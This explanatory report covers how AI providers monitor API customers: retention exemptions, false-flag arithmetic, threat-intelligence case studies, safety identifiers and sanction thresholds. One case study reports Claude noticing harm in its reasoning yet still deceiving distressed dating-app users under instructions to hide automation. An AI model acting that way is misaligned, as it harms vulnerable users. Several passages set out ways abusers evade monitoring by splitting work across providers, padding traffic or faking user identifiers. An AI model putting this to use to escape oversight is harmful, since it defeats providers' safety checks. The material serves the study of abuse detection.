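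OpenAI requires customers to apply for Zero Data Retention (ZDR) or for Modified Abuse Monitoring, which also keeps their content out of the abuse logs but restricts fewer product features. Approved customers are responsible for making sure their end users follow OpenAI's policies. Even under ZDR, OpenAI keeps images for manual review if they may show child sexual abuse.

OpenAI can also withdraw these exemptions for particular models if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must first notify the customer in writing, which gives a dishonest customer time to change its behaviour. OpenAI may then keep the requests that its classifiers flag and have people read them.

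Some customers seek an exemption because of where they want to store data. An OpenAI customer needs approval for special abuse-monitoring controls before it can store data in a region outside the United States. A European company may therefore end up with less human oversight even if its work isn't especially sensitive.

Microsoft's exemption, modified abuse monitoring, removes storage and human review but may leave automated review in place. Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate without human review. If its software detects severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can limit access or ask the customer to turn human review back on to reduce the risk of future limits.

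Large companies can get these exemptions more easily. Microsoft considers applications only from customers and partners that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and it may apply stricter criteria to some advanced models. In September 2025, Google Cloud's prompt logging applied only to customers without an invoiced billing account, which larger businesses tend to have. Providers have some reason to trust big companies, which are easier to identify and have more to lose from a ban. But a large integrator may also have millions of end users the provider knows nothing about.

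Anthropic's temporary exemption for Fable models is narrower. It lets eligible organisations use the models with zero data retention for their own internal business applications while Anthropic introduces Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Some products built on Claude may extend this option to their own eligible business customers. The usage policy and real-time classifiers still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption. Limiting it mostly to internal use avoids the worst case, where a provider keeps no records of requests from anonymous members of the public.

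### What the traffic doesn't show

A provider can misjudge a product even from complete logs, because the logs don't record what the integrator does with the model's answer. If the integrator blocks a dangerous answer, the log still contains a harmful output, though no user saw it. An integrator could also remove a warning that the model had included, and the product would then seem safer from the log than it is.

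The provider usually doesn't know an end user's age either. OpenAI advises integrators to generally require users to register and log in, and says that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces risk further. It leaves the choice to the integrator, and its guide to safety practices doesn't mention age checks.

A user's message may not show whether the user is a child. When a child asks a talking bear where the matches are, the toy's software may turn the speech into text before sending it to a language model. An adult looking for a way to light a candle could send the same sentence. A classifier could detect that the product is for children if the system prompt includes an instruction to speak as a bear to a four-year-old. A prompt with only the instruction "be friendly and use short words" is much weaker evidence.

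A model could try to estimate a user's age from vocabulary, school subjects or references to parents. The provider could question the integrator based on such an estimate, but it would be poor evidence for closing the integrator's account, because a parent may be asking for help with a child's homework and a 15-year-old may write like an adult.

### Who monitors on a cloud platform

Microsoft, not OpenAI, hosts and monitors Azure OpenAI, and it doesn't make customers' prompts or outputs available to OpenAI. OpenAI therefore can't search them for signs of a customer it has already found misusing its own API.

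Amazon itself also monitors Bedrock. When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, AWS required customers to agree that it could share their data with Anthropic before they could use the model. AWS has since replaced this requirement with a setting that allows its own staff to review customers' text. Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access, but AWS does not pass the text to Anthropic. If a customer's settings forbid retention, Bedrock returns an error instead of running the model.

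On Google Cloud, retained prompts for the Covered Models also stay with Google. It keeps prompts for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for up to 30 days and uses its own abuse monitoring to enforce Anthropic's terms. Anthropic therefore has to rely on Google's and Amazon's judgement in interpreting its rules.

Microsoft offers Claude differently from OpenAI's models. Anthropic runs the Claude service in Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, even when the computers belong to Azure. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that when Azure hosts the model, prompts and flagged content stay on Azure, where Anthropic can review them. Anthropic stores the safety classifiers' scores on its own systems outside Azure. The Fable and Mythos models run only on Anthropic's infrastructure.

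This gives Anthropic a better view of misuse, but some customers don't want a second company handling their data. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) quoted a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, did not allow Anthropic's models through Foundry for this reason. European companies also objected that Claude had no European data zone, whereas they could run OpenAI's models on Azure within the European Union.

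Dividing the monitoring between companies makes a pattern of misuse easier to hide. Someone could research a target through Anthropic's API and write the attack code through Bedrock. Anthropic would have evidence of the research and Amazon of the code, but neither would have much reason to contact the other unless its own evidence looked suspicious enough.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 break the rules. Its detector catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers. All numbers in this example are hypothetical.

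The detector correctly flags 900 violators. But 1% of the 999,000 honest accounts is 9,990, so it flags 10,890 accounts in total, and only about 8% of them have done anything wrong. If *p* is the share of accounts that break the rules, *s* the share of violators the detector catches and *f* the share of honest accounts it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are correct is:

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

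In this case, the share of flagged customers who are violators is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or about 0.08. It is low because honest customers outnumber violators by 999 to one, so a small error rate among them produces many false flags.

The provider could make the detector stricter. Suppose it now catches 60% of violators and wrongly flags only 0.05% of honest accounts.

| | Original detector | Stricter detector |
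|---|---|---|
| Violators flagged | 900 | 600 |
| Violators missed | 100 | 400 |
| Honest accounts flagged | 9,990 | About 500 |
| Share of flags that are correct | About 8% | About 55% |

If the provider automatically banned every flagged account, it would ban 11 honest customers for each violator with the original detector. With the stricter detector, it would ban five honest customers for every six violators and leave 400 violators active. Each wrongful ban would also affect the product's end users.

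A second review can remove most of the false flags without letting so many violators go. If people spent ten minutes on each of the 10,890 accounts, the work would take 1,815 hours, or a 40-hour week for about 45 people. Suppose instead that an AI model reviewed the accounts first, confirming 95% of the violators and clearing 95% of the honest accounts. About 855 violators and 500 honest accounts would remain, which people could review in about 226 hours, or a week's work for six people.

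This calculation assumes that the AI reviewer's errors are independent of the detector's. If both models misclassify medical questions, the reviewer will clear fewer honest health companies than expected. Adding a third model with the same weakness would not help much. Asking the customer for an explanation or looking at its website would help more, because either could provide information that isn't in the traffic.

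A detector is also more reliable when the provider applies it to a group in which violations are common. Suppose the provider checked only accounts that shared payment details with a banned customer, and 5% of them were violators. With the original error rates, about 83% of flags would be correct. Automatic suspension would be easier to defend for this group, though it would still affect some honest people, such as a freelancer who had paid with a banned client's card.

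The calculations so far assume that all violators are equally easy to detect, but the 100 that the original detector misses are unlikely to be a random sample. A fraudster who pastes the same threatening message into hundreds of requests will probably trigger the detector, but a more careful violator can ask for ordinary marketing copy, translations and computer code, then combine them outside the model for a purpose that no traffic scan can detect.

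## Investigating operations that traffic scans miss

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for suppliers in China and Hong Kong, draft tender documents and write emails asking for quotes. The manager's briefings to a director described the work as a way around European trade controls, and Anthropic says the customers were probably Russian government bodies and defence companies. It says such cases are particularly hard to detect because each request seems mundane by itself.

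Providers give these cases to threat-intelligence teams, which study the people behind the accounts as well as the text those accounts send. The teams try to establish who runs an operation, what it is for and which other accounts belong to it, and they can search the web and other companies' findings. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an approach based on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". The teams publish selected cases. OpenAI has done this since 2024, and Anthropic and Google have their own series of reports.

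### From a lead to a ban

Some leads come from the provider's own filters. In May 2026, a classifier at Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and escapes immune defences. Investigators looked further because the applicants planned to do the research at a military institute. They traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell access. The platform used a zero-data-retention service to hide what its customers wrote. Anthropic still did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon, according to comments by Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

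Investigators also search without waiting for an alert. Anthropic says it found four of its six published conventional-weapons cases through internal investigations into suspected weapons development. In another search, it examined 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Providers also get leads from one another and from watchdog groups. OpenAI began investigating a Russian propaganda operation after reading a 2024 threat report by Meta, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2024). OpenAI suspended the toy-maker FoloToy after the watchdog group PIRG reported what the company's talking bear had said to testers.

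It is harder to tell how often journalists or governments supply the first lead. The FBI issued a public warning about fake law firms that offered to recover fraud victims' money, and OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts used for the same scam. OpenAI cites the warning as evidence of the scam's impact but doesn't say whether it prompted the investigation.

Once investigators find a suspicious account, they look for others controlled by the same person or group. Anthropic connected two groups of accounts in a Chinese surveillance operation through shared infrastructure. In another case, it found that an account had logged in through the same proxies (computers that relay traffic and hide its origin) as a banned account farm. Payment details can also help, as with one large pool of fraudulent accounts that relied on virtual payment cards and disposable email addresses. None of these signs is strong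 evidence alone, since thousands of unrelated people may use the same commercial VPN.

Linking accounts can also bring in some that did nothing harmful. Anthropic identified nine accounts belonging to a group, probably of Russian freelancers, that was building software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight of them handled only ordinary freelance work. In its weapons-development cases, Anthropic bans every account it can link to the actor. This makes sense if the same people control all nine accounts, because they could otherwise move the drone work to another one. But a mistaken link would cut off an innocent customer.

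Public sources can reveal what an operation does outside the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community in Israel. The investigators checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 had come from elsewhere on the internet. One, on migration, carried the name of an Australian professor of food science. The operators had not used OpenAI's models to write any of the site's articles, so scanning their ChatGPT traffic could not have exposed the copying.

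Investigators then state who they think is responsible and how sure they are. Anthropic had high confidence that the two groups of accounts in the Chinese surveillance operation belonged to one actor, but only medium confidence that the actor was a contractor with government clients. The difference makes sense, because Anthropic could observe the shared infrastructure directly but had to infer the clients from the style and subject of the work. OpenAI expresses its confidence with words such as "likely" and "very likely".

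Finally, the provider bans the accounts and may share indicators, which are details such as web domains, IP addresses, file names and recurring phrases that other companies can search for in their own records. An AI company might use them to find the same operator among its customers, and a bank or social network might use them to find the operator's victims.

### The fake dating apps

A China-based studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to chat with their users. It advertised the service as fully human, but about three in four profiles in a user's feed were AI personas. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas, which produced roughly 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people. That was about two messages a second across the network, but at most 94 per person on average, or fewer than seven a day, which would be unremarkable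 in any chat app.

The remaining profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio recruited as gig workers and paid for each message, video call and social media follow. These workers gave sceptical users proof that a match was a real person. The studio also used models from several providers, each for a separate job that could look innocent on its own.

| Job | Who or what did it | How it could look in isolation |
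|---|---|---|
| Chatting as an invented person | Claude | Role-play in a companion app |
| Suggesting three short replies for a worker to choose from | A small model from another provider | A writing aid |
| Producing profile pictures | An image-editing model | Ordinary portrait editing |
| Taking video calls and following users on social media | Gig workers | A real person using a dating app |

Claude received standing instructions never to disclose that a persona was automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take the conversation through a fixed series of stages. These instructions would be alarming in a customer-service bot, but an honest companion app can send almost identical text. Its users know that they are talking to software, and its developer may still tell the model to stay in character.

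The difference lay in what the studio had told its users and how it charged them. Users got a limited number of messages and matches, and bought more with in-app coins. The apps' software invented likes and visitors, played pre-recorded "video" when no worker was free, and tracked which users were becoming suspicious. Anthropic concluded that neither the deception nor the way it made money was visible in any single exchange.

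In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, however, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still answered in character. In some of these, the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. A classifier that checked the reasoning as well as the reply might have flagged these cases, though a handful of flags among millions of messages would have been easy to dismiss.

Anthropic doesn't explain what first made it suspicious. The studio's biggest mistake may have been using Claude for programming, because technical documents, unlike chats, can describe a whole product. Anthropic obtained developer documentation for a control that switched on only while Apple or Google was reviewing an app. The studio had also varied the names inside its code so that the stores' similarity checks would not connect the apps. It could also hide a browser that sent payments to outside processors.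 Most of the accounts were also vulnerable to detection because they came through Chinese proxy resellers, which Anthropic tries to detect regardless of what their customers write about.

Anthropic banned the studio's throwaway organisations and its employees' personal accounts. It told the other AI companies how the studio was using their models, and told Apple and Google who the app publishers were and how they had evaded review. It also published web domains, an IP address and app names. This sharing mattered because a ban by Anthropic alone would have left the studio with its apps, workers and paying users, and it would have needed only another model to generate the conversations. Anthropic did not report whether Apple or Google removed the apps.

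### A year of accounts banned for cyber misuse

Individual cases can't show what most offenders do. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, looked for broader patterns among 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. The researchers selected those with enough detail to analyse, so the 832 are neither a random sample nor a full count of the accounts banned for hacking that year.

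The researchers summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques described in the summaries, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This gave them 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

They also gave each actor a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three components: how threatening the actor seemed, how much Claude had helped with the intended harm, and how much damage the activity had caused or could cause. Traditional cyber-risk formulas multiply their factors, so a zero for any one of them makes the total zero. Someone who had built working malware but had no known victim might therefore score zero, whereas adding the components still gives that person a score. The score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

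Most of the actors used Claude to prepare attacks. Some 560 of them, or 67%, used it to develop malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, moving from one computer to others inside a network after breaking in. These 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which gives the most weight to hands-on techniques such as lateral movement.

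The number of techniques an actor used was a poor guide to risk. The least skilled actors used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). A state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic stopped in 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, but several low-risk actors used more. The campaign was dangerous because its operators had built software that let Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help. A detector that ranked accounts by the variety of their suspicious requests would have missed this automation.

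The share of actors with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues argue that AI is helping attackers do more dangerous work, and point to growth in techniques that attackers use after entering a network. But they accept that better detection may also have contributed. If Anthropic became better at recognising serious attackers during the year, their share of the bans would have risen even if the attackers had not changed.

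### Investigations by OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's reports rely heavily on what operators reveal when they use ChatGPT for office work. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, February 2026) described a romance scam that targeted young Indonesian men and very likely originated in Cambodia. The scammers behind the operation, which OpenAI called Date Bait, used social media ads to lead targets to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. They then used workers and automated messages to press the targets to pay for a series of "tasks". OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer.

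This scam resembled the fake dating apps, but its purpose was much easier to see. Staff used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to write daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, the amount staff hoped to take in a final payment. In isolated cases, users asking for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". If the operation had sent OpenAI only the receptionist's side of the conversation, investigators would have had far less evidence.

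An operator's own records can also mislead. The Date Bait messages suggested that the scammers dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure.

The problem came up again in October 2026, when OpenAI exposed two covert influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. The reports discussed wages, hiring and dismissals at the Social Research Center, a supposed Latin American think tank (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*). OpenAI inferred that the Russians controlled the centre, and that its local employees didn't know whom they worked for. But the operators had an obvious reason to exaggerate to their superiors, and NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for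 influence campaigns* (2026) reported that they took credit for events they had not caused.

OpenAI therefore looked for effects outside ChatGPT. It found, for instance, that the operation had spread a fake audio clip claiming that the authorities were about to cut off water to La Paz, and that the Bolivian government had publicly denied the story. The Iranian operators had invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. OpenAI rated the Russian operation 5 and the Iranian one 4 on a six-level scale of how far influence operations spread. Most of the operations it tracks rate 1 or 2.

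*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published by OpenAI in June 2026, describes two Chinese operations at the bottom of the scale. One posted comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills, and the other criticised American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI used behaviour to connect the second operation to accounts on X that falsely claimed hackers had stolen their ChatGPT data, although none of these accounts appeared to have posted text from its models. They repeatedly promoted the operation's posts, and some of them quoted the same unrelated post as the operation's accounts within a few hours.

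This is reasonable evidence of coordination, and X had apparently suspended the accounts that quoted the post, without relying on OpenAI's assessment. But OpenAI had a commercial interest in the outcome, because it was investigating attacks on its own reputation and its industry's building plans. It did acknowledge that the posts about data centres exploited real public concerns about energy prices, and that it could not establish which institution was behind the campaign against tariffs.

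Google can investigate some attacks from the victim's side. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on activity in Gemini, the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, a Google company that responds to break-ins. Combining these sources helps when Gemini's traffic shows only part of an attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google's researchers found malware that, while running, requested code for specific tasks from the Gemini API. In the API logs, such a request might look like a programmer asking for help, but someone who has also examined the malware knows what the code is for.

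Google has also investigated products that criminals sell to one another. Xanthorox's sellers claimed that it was a private, custom-built AI for writing malware and phishing messages, but it combined commercial and open-source AI tools, as Security Affairs reported in *Google: state-backed hackers exploit Gemini AI for cyber recon and attacks*. A provider that finds its model inside such a product can disrupt many criminal customers at once by cutting off the seller's access, at least until the seller connects another model.

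### What the published cases leave out

Anthropic says that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The cases show how unusual operations worked, but not how common such operations are or how many the company missed. The reports are also unlikely to include careless integrators, such as a toy-maker whose bear is badly filtered, because these cases teach investigators nothing new about organised crime. Such products may still harm more people than some of the operations in the reports.

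Providers also seldom say how long an operation ran before they detected it. The two weeks in the dating-app case are only the period Anthropic measured, and the apps may have been running for much longer. The drone developers began work in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic's report covers activity that Anthropic had stopped by August, so they had at most about three and a half months. In a Yemeni case, a weapons group test-fired a guided rocket and returned to Claude within hours to work out why the test had failed. By the time of the ban in another case, a consultant working with Mali's intelligence service had used Claude to build a surveillance platform that could run without Claude. Without consistent start and end dates, nobody outside the companies can tell whether detection is getting faster.

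Outsiders can check only part of the evidence for an attribution. After OpenAI published its findings on the International Burke Institute, the institute disputed the French newspaper Le Monde's coverage of them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* noted that the institute's website still named UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied. Anyone can also compare the site's articles with the originals. But the evidence that people in Russia were writing the institute's social media posts is in account records that OpenAI has not published. OpenAI could not determine how those people were connected to the institute or to the individuals who represented it in Israel.

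Providers sometimes have good reason to keep details secret. Anthropic withheld the names of the laboratories and countries in its biological cases because the people involved were working scientists, and it did not accuse them of intending harm. Publishing login records could also teach other operators how to avoid detection. An independent auditor with confidential access could check the attributions without making those details public.

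Most published cases concern people who used the provider's own products, which is the largest gap for readers interested in integrators. About 80% of the actors in the 832-account study had used Claude Code, and OpenAI's influence cases are mostly about ChatGPT accounts. In a rare exception from 2024, the Russian propaganda group Doppelganger reached OpenAI's models through another company's API to get around the ban on Russian users. OpenAI suspended that API, according to *Disinformation Documented*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

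Other exceptions, such as the dating-app studio and the API customer in Date Bait, were part of the fraud. The provider had no honest business to preserve in those cases, so it could close every account it found. Honest integrators appear in Anthropic's report mainly as victims of attackers who stole their API keys. The published cases offer much less guidance on how to handle a legitimate product that a few end users abuse, or one whose developer has made a dangerous mistake and is willing to fix it.

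## Choosing between a warning, a partial block and a suspension

OpenAI's *Safety checks* gives an honest integrator with a few abusive end users some idea of what to expect. It describes a process that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. Classifiers sort requests by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high-risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If those requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the whole organisation's access to GPT-5.

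A developer therefore has about a week after reading the email to search its logs, close abusive accounts and tighten its filters. But OpenAI doesn't publish how many risky requests count as "repeatedly", or whether a single one after that week is enough to lose access. The developer of a large app can't eliminate risky requests entirely, so it has to guess how far to reduce them.

OpenAI has good reason to wait for repeated flags, because its monitors make many mistakes on difficult cases. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a document on the model's tests and safeguards, reports that the monitor for dangerous biology caught about 84% of the dangerous examples in a deliberately hard test set, but about 35% of its flags were wrong. OpenAI had chosen to catch more dangerous content even though this meant more false alarms. Error rates on ordinary traffic will differ.

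The process is also narrow. It ends access to a model, so an integrator might keep its product running on an older one, although OpenAI can also block the whole account. OpenAI currently blocks individual end users for suspicious activity involving biology and chemistry. It publishes no similar timetable for a toy bear that talks about sex or an app that gives bad legal advice.

OpenAI can also delay answers to a user who may be breaking the rules. Chatbots usually stream an answer, showing each piece of text as the model produces it, but OpenAI can hold the answer back until it has finished further checks. The user notices only a delay unless the answer fails the checks, in which case they see none of it.

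### Stricter rules for cybersecurity

OpenAI has a separate procedure for models that it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity, the top two levels of its internal risk scale. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may suspend the customer's access to the model while it reviews the activity, and the customer's requests then return an error. For a customer with zero data retention, OpenAI may also reject individual requests, sometimes partway through an answer.

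The GPT-5 process usually gives a customer seven days to fix the problem before losing access, but under the cybersecurity rules seven days appears to be the length of the suspension itself. OpenAI tells customers to contact support if they need access back before "the 7-day period ends". A security firm could therefore lose a week's work over a false alarm and have to argue its case in the meantime. OpenAI acknowledges that it is still calibrating these systems and that they may sometimes flag legitimate research.

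The rules also apply to developers outside OpenAI's Daybreak programme for specialist customers. OpenAI rates all three of its general-purpose GPT-5.6 models High for cybersecurity, so an ordinary coding assistant built on one of them could trigger a suspension. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was OpenAI's first model to reach Critical. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, given the right tools but no step-by-step human guidance. An attacker with this help could do a lot of damage during a seven-day warning period, which is probably why OpenAI suspends first.

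### What Google and Anthropic promise

Google lists four measures it may take against Gemini API customers who break its rules, ranging from emailing the customer to closing the account. It says only that it "may" take these steps, and sets no deadlines between them. Google describes the email as a way to understand the customer's use case and explore how to make it comply, and it reserves closure for serious violations. A developer who makes a minor mistake can therefore reasonably expect a conversation with Google, but isn't guaranteed one.

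Anthropic's usage policy sets no order for its sanctions. Since the November 2026 revision, Anthropic can also impose them when it only suspects a violation. The previous wording, which ConductAtlas recorded earlier that year, allowed it to act "if we learn that you have violated" the policy.

The policy applies the same standard, suspicion, to both warnings and termination. That is sensible for a warning, which does little harm to an innocent customer, but it is a low standard for termination. A developer's blog post, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, found an explicit promise of a warning before suspension on one of Anthropic's help pages, but only in a passage about illegal content and abuse reports.

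According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the company warns API customers when violations across their entire account reach certain thresholds. A company that runs a tutoring app and a crime-fiction game under one account would therefore have violations from both counted together, and the game's players could put the tutoring app at risk.

### How safety identifiers work

A safety identifier lets a provider count suspicious requests separately for each end user. Suppose someone logs in to a writing assistant with an email address. The developer's server runs the address through a hash function, a calculation that always turns the same input into the same string of characters but is hard to reverse. The server then attaches that string to every request the person makes. OpenAI can see that 16 suspicious requests came from one user without learning who the user is.

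If OpenAI decides to act against the user, it can send the developer a notice. OpenAI's *Safety*, a reference page for programmers, describes a notice that contains the user's identifier and is marked as a warning or a deactivation. The developer can use the identifier to find the account in its own database and investigate. In a high-confidence case, OpenAI blocks the identifier, and every later request that includes it returns an error. Other users can keep using the product.

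OpenAI can't currently unblock an identifier. This is a serious weakness, because even a careful system will sometimes block the wrong person. The developer could give a wrongly blocked user a new identifier, but OpenAI tells developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. In the traffic, the replacement identifier would look much like a new account opened to evade the block.

The system depends on the developer using it properly. OpenAI lets products without a login send a session ID instead, but a user may get a new one by starting a new session. Identifiers also don't carry over between OpenAI's interfaces, so a developer that adds a voice feature has to attach the same identifier to voice requests too. A dishonest developer can attach a different made-up identifier to every request, so that no single "user" reaches a threshold.

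OpenAI probably keeps identifiers optional partly because many products have no end users to identify, such as software that sorts a company's invoices overnight. Other products collect as little as possible about their users, and even a hashed identifier lets a provider connect everything one person has typed. Anthropic also leaves the choice to the developer. Its *API Safeguards Tools* says the company can pinpoint violations more precisely if developers pass on user IDs, and asks them to hash the IDs first.

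A developer that declines to supply user identifiers can lose its own access. If OpenAI sees repeated requests for harmful biological information, it will recommend that the developer start using identifiers, and it may revoke access to GPT-5 if the developer refuses. Under the cybersecurity rules, OpenAI may suspend a single user, after human review and warnings, if the developer supplies identifiers. If the developer doesn't, OpenAI may suspend the entire organisation, and it doesn't mention review or warnings beforehand in that case, even though the suspension affects more people.

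### An app with 50,000 users, 25 of them abusive

Suppose the writing assistant has 50,000 end users, who together send 500,000 requests a day. Twenty-five of them each send 20 harmful requests a day, or 500 in total. The provider's classifier catches 80% of harmful requests and wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless ones. It therefore flags about 450 requests a day, 400 correctly and 50 wrongly.

Without user IDs, the provider sees one account with 450 flags and can't tell whether they come from 25 people or 450. It can refuse the flagged requests, but to stop the abusers completely it has to rely on the developer or suspend the account. A developer that has stored a user ID with each API call, as Anthropic advises, can run its own filter over the logs, find the worst offenders and close their accounts within the week. If the developer hasn't stored them, the provider may cut off 49,975 innocent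 people to stop 25 abusers.

With identifiers, the provider sees 25 users with about 16 flags each and, if the false flags are scattered at random, about 50 users with one flag each. Blocking every flagged user would cut off two innocent people for every abuser. A threshold of five flags a day would catch all 25 abusers and almost certainly spare everyone else.

False flags are rarely spread so evenly, however. Three nurses who use the assistant to write about overdoses could account for nearly all 50 of them. Each would have about as many flags as an abuser, so an automatic rule would block all three. A reviewer who read a few of their requests would probably see the difference. Even if nobody checked and all three lost access for good, this would do far less harm than suspending the whole app.

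The developer could also ask a nurse to confirm their job, or limit a suspected fraudster to a few messages a day.

### Counting flags or measuring their rate

Without identifiers, the choice of threshold can matter more than how a customer behaves. The table applies two possible rules to a week's traffic from four customers: the writing assistant, a clinic whose questions about drug doses often trigger the classifier, a phishing gang, and a hobbyist with one false flag. One rule triggers a warning at 100 flags, and the other does so when at least 1% of requests raise a flag.

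| Customer | Requests | Flags | Share flagged | 100-flag rule | 1% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing assistant | 3,500,000 | 3,150 | 0.09% | Warning | No action |
| Clinic | 2,000 | 30 | 1.5% | No action | Warning |
| Phishing gang | 500 | 400 | 80% | Warning | Warning |
| Hobbyist | 50 | 1 | 2% | No action | Warning |

Even with all 25 abusers removed, the assistant would get about 350 false flags a week, too many to satisfy the 100-flag rule. At this error rate, a customer with no abusers can expect to reach 100 flags once it sends a million requests a week.

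Under the 1% rule, the assistant could collect 35,000 flags a week before the provider reacted, enough to hide about 310 equally active abusers instead of 25. A hobbyist who sends 50 requests a week has a 0.5% chance of getting at least one false flag that week. If the provider has 100,000 customers like that, about 500 of them would get an undeserved warning every week.

The gang can also adapt. Under the 100-flag rule, it could spread its work over five accounts and collect only 80 flags on each. Under the 1% rule, it could keep one account and pad its traffic with about 40,000 harmless requests, which would cost little if they were short.

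A provider could require both a minimum count and a minimum rate, say 20 flags and 1%. This would spare the hobbyist and still catch the gang, unless the gang spread its work more thinly. The clinic would get a warning but could easily explain itself. The rule would still miss the assistant, so the provider would need a separate threshold for each end user. It can apply one only if the developer sends user identifiers.

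Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes its thresholds or says whether they are counts, rates or a mixture. Secrecy makes it harder for abusers to stay just below the limit, but honest developers also can't tell how close they are to a warning, or whether they will exceed the limit simply by attracting more users.

### Which violations are serious enough to skip the warning

Identifiers and thresholds help little when the developer's own design breaks the rules. The provider then has to judge how serious the breach is, and only some of the factors it considers are in writing.

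Repeated violations are the clearest factor in the providers' written policies. OpenAI may permanently close an account if violations continue after a warning, or if the customer doesn't fix the problem by the deadline in the warning. Anthropic lists repeated violations among its reasons for banning accounts.

OpenAI's written rules also give child exploitation, facilitating violence, harassment and fraud as examples of conduct that can get an account closed. *Our commitment to community safety* says that OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately once it decides that someone has committed a bannable offence, and that it has zero tolerance for using its tools to assist violence. These rules fit a user who asks for abuse images or help with an attack much better than they fit a careless toy-maker. OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy suggests that it treats a badly filtered product for children as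 serious too, but that is an inference from one case.

The rules only partly address cooperation. A developer who responds quickly benefits from OpenAI's deadlines and from Google's offer to discuss a customer's use case, but neither company promises leniency in return.

Intent is the least explicit of these factors. OpenAI can suspend a business customer for any violation, deliberate or not. Its rules against bypassing safeguards come closest to addressing intent, since people seldom do that by accident. But OpenAI has sometimes put intent first when explaining a ban in public, as it did with the developer of a political chatbot in January 2024.

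### A rifle that took spoken orders

In January 2025, a video spread online of a motorised rifle that aimed and fired on spoken command. Its maker, an engineer who calls himself STS 3D, had connected it to OpenAI's Realtime API, which handles live voice conversations. When he said "we're under attack from the front left and front right", the rifle turned and fired what appeared to be blanks at the walls.

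OpenAI's rules forbade using its services to develop or use weapons, or to automate certain systems that can affect people's safety. In *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle*, Tangermann quoted a spokesperson who said OpenAI had "proactively identified" the violation and told the developer to stop before the reporter asked about it.

That shows only that OpenAI acted before this particular inquiry. The video was on X by 7 January, according to a post reproduced by fortytwofficial, a Turkish-language website. Two days later, readers were discussing the cut-off in the comments on Slashdot's *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* (2025). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* reported that OpenAI had watched the video, although the company's quoted statement doesn't mention it. The publicity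 therefore probably came before OpenAI's action. Monitoring could in principle have found the rifle earlier, but someone testing a video game might give the model the same orders.

It is also slightly unclear which sanction OpenAI chose. Its quoted statement describes a notice to stop, which sounds like a warning. But The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks developer who linked ChatGPT to weapons system* reported that the company revoked the engineer's API access, and the other reports also describe a cut-off. If these reports are right, OpenAI went straight to revocation although there was no report of an injury. That would fit its written rules on weapons, and the decision would have been fairly easy anyway, because this was one man's project and no innocent end users would lose a service.

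### A chatbot that posed as a candidate

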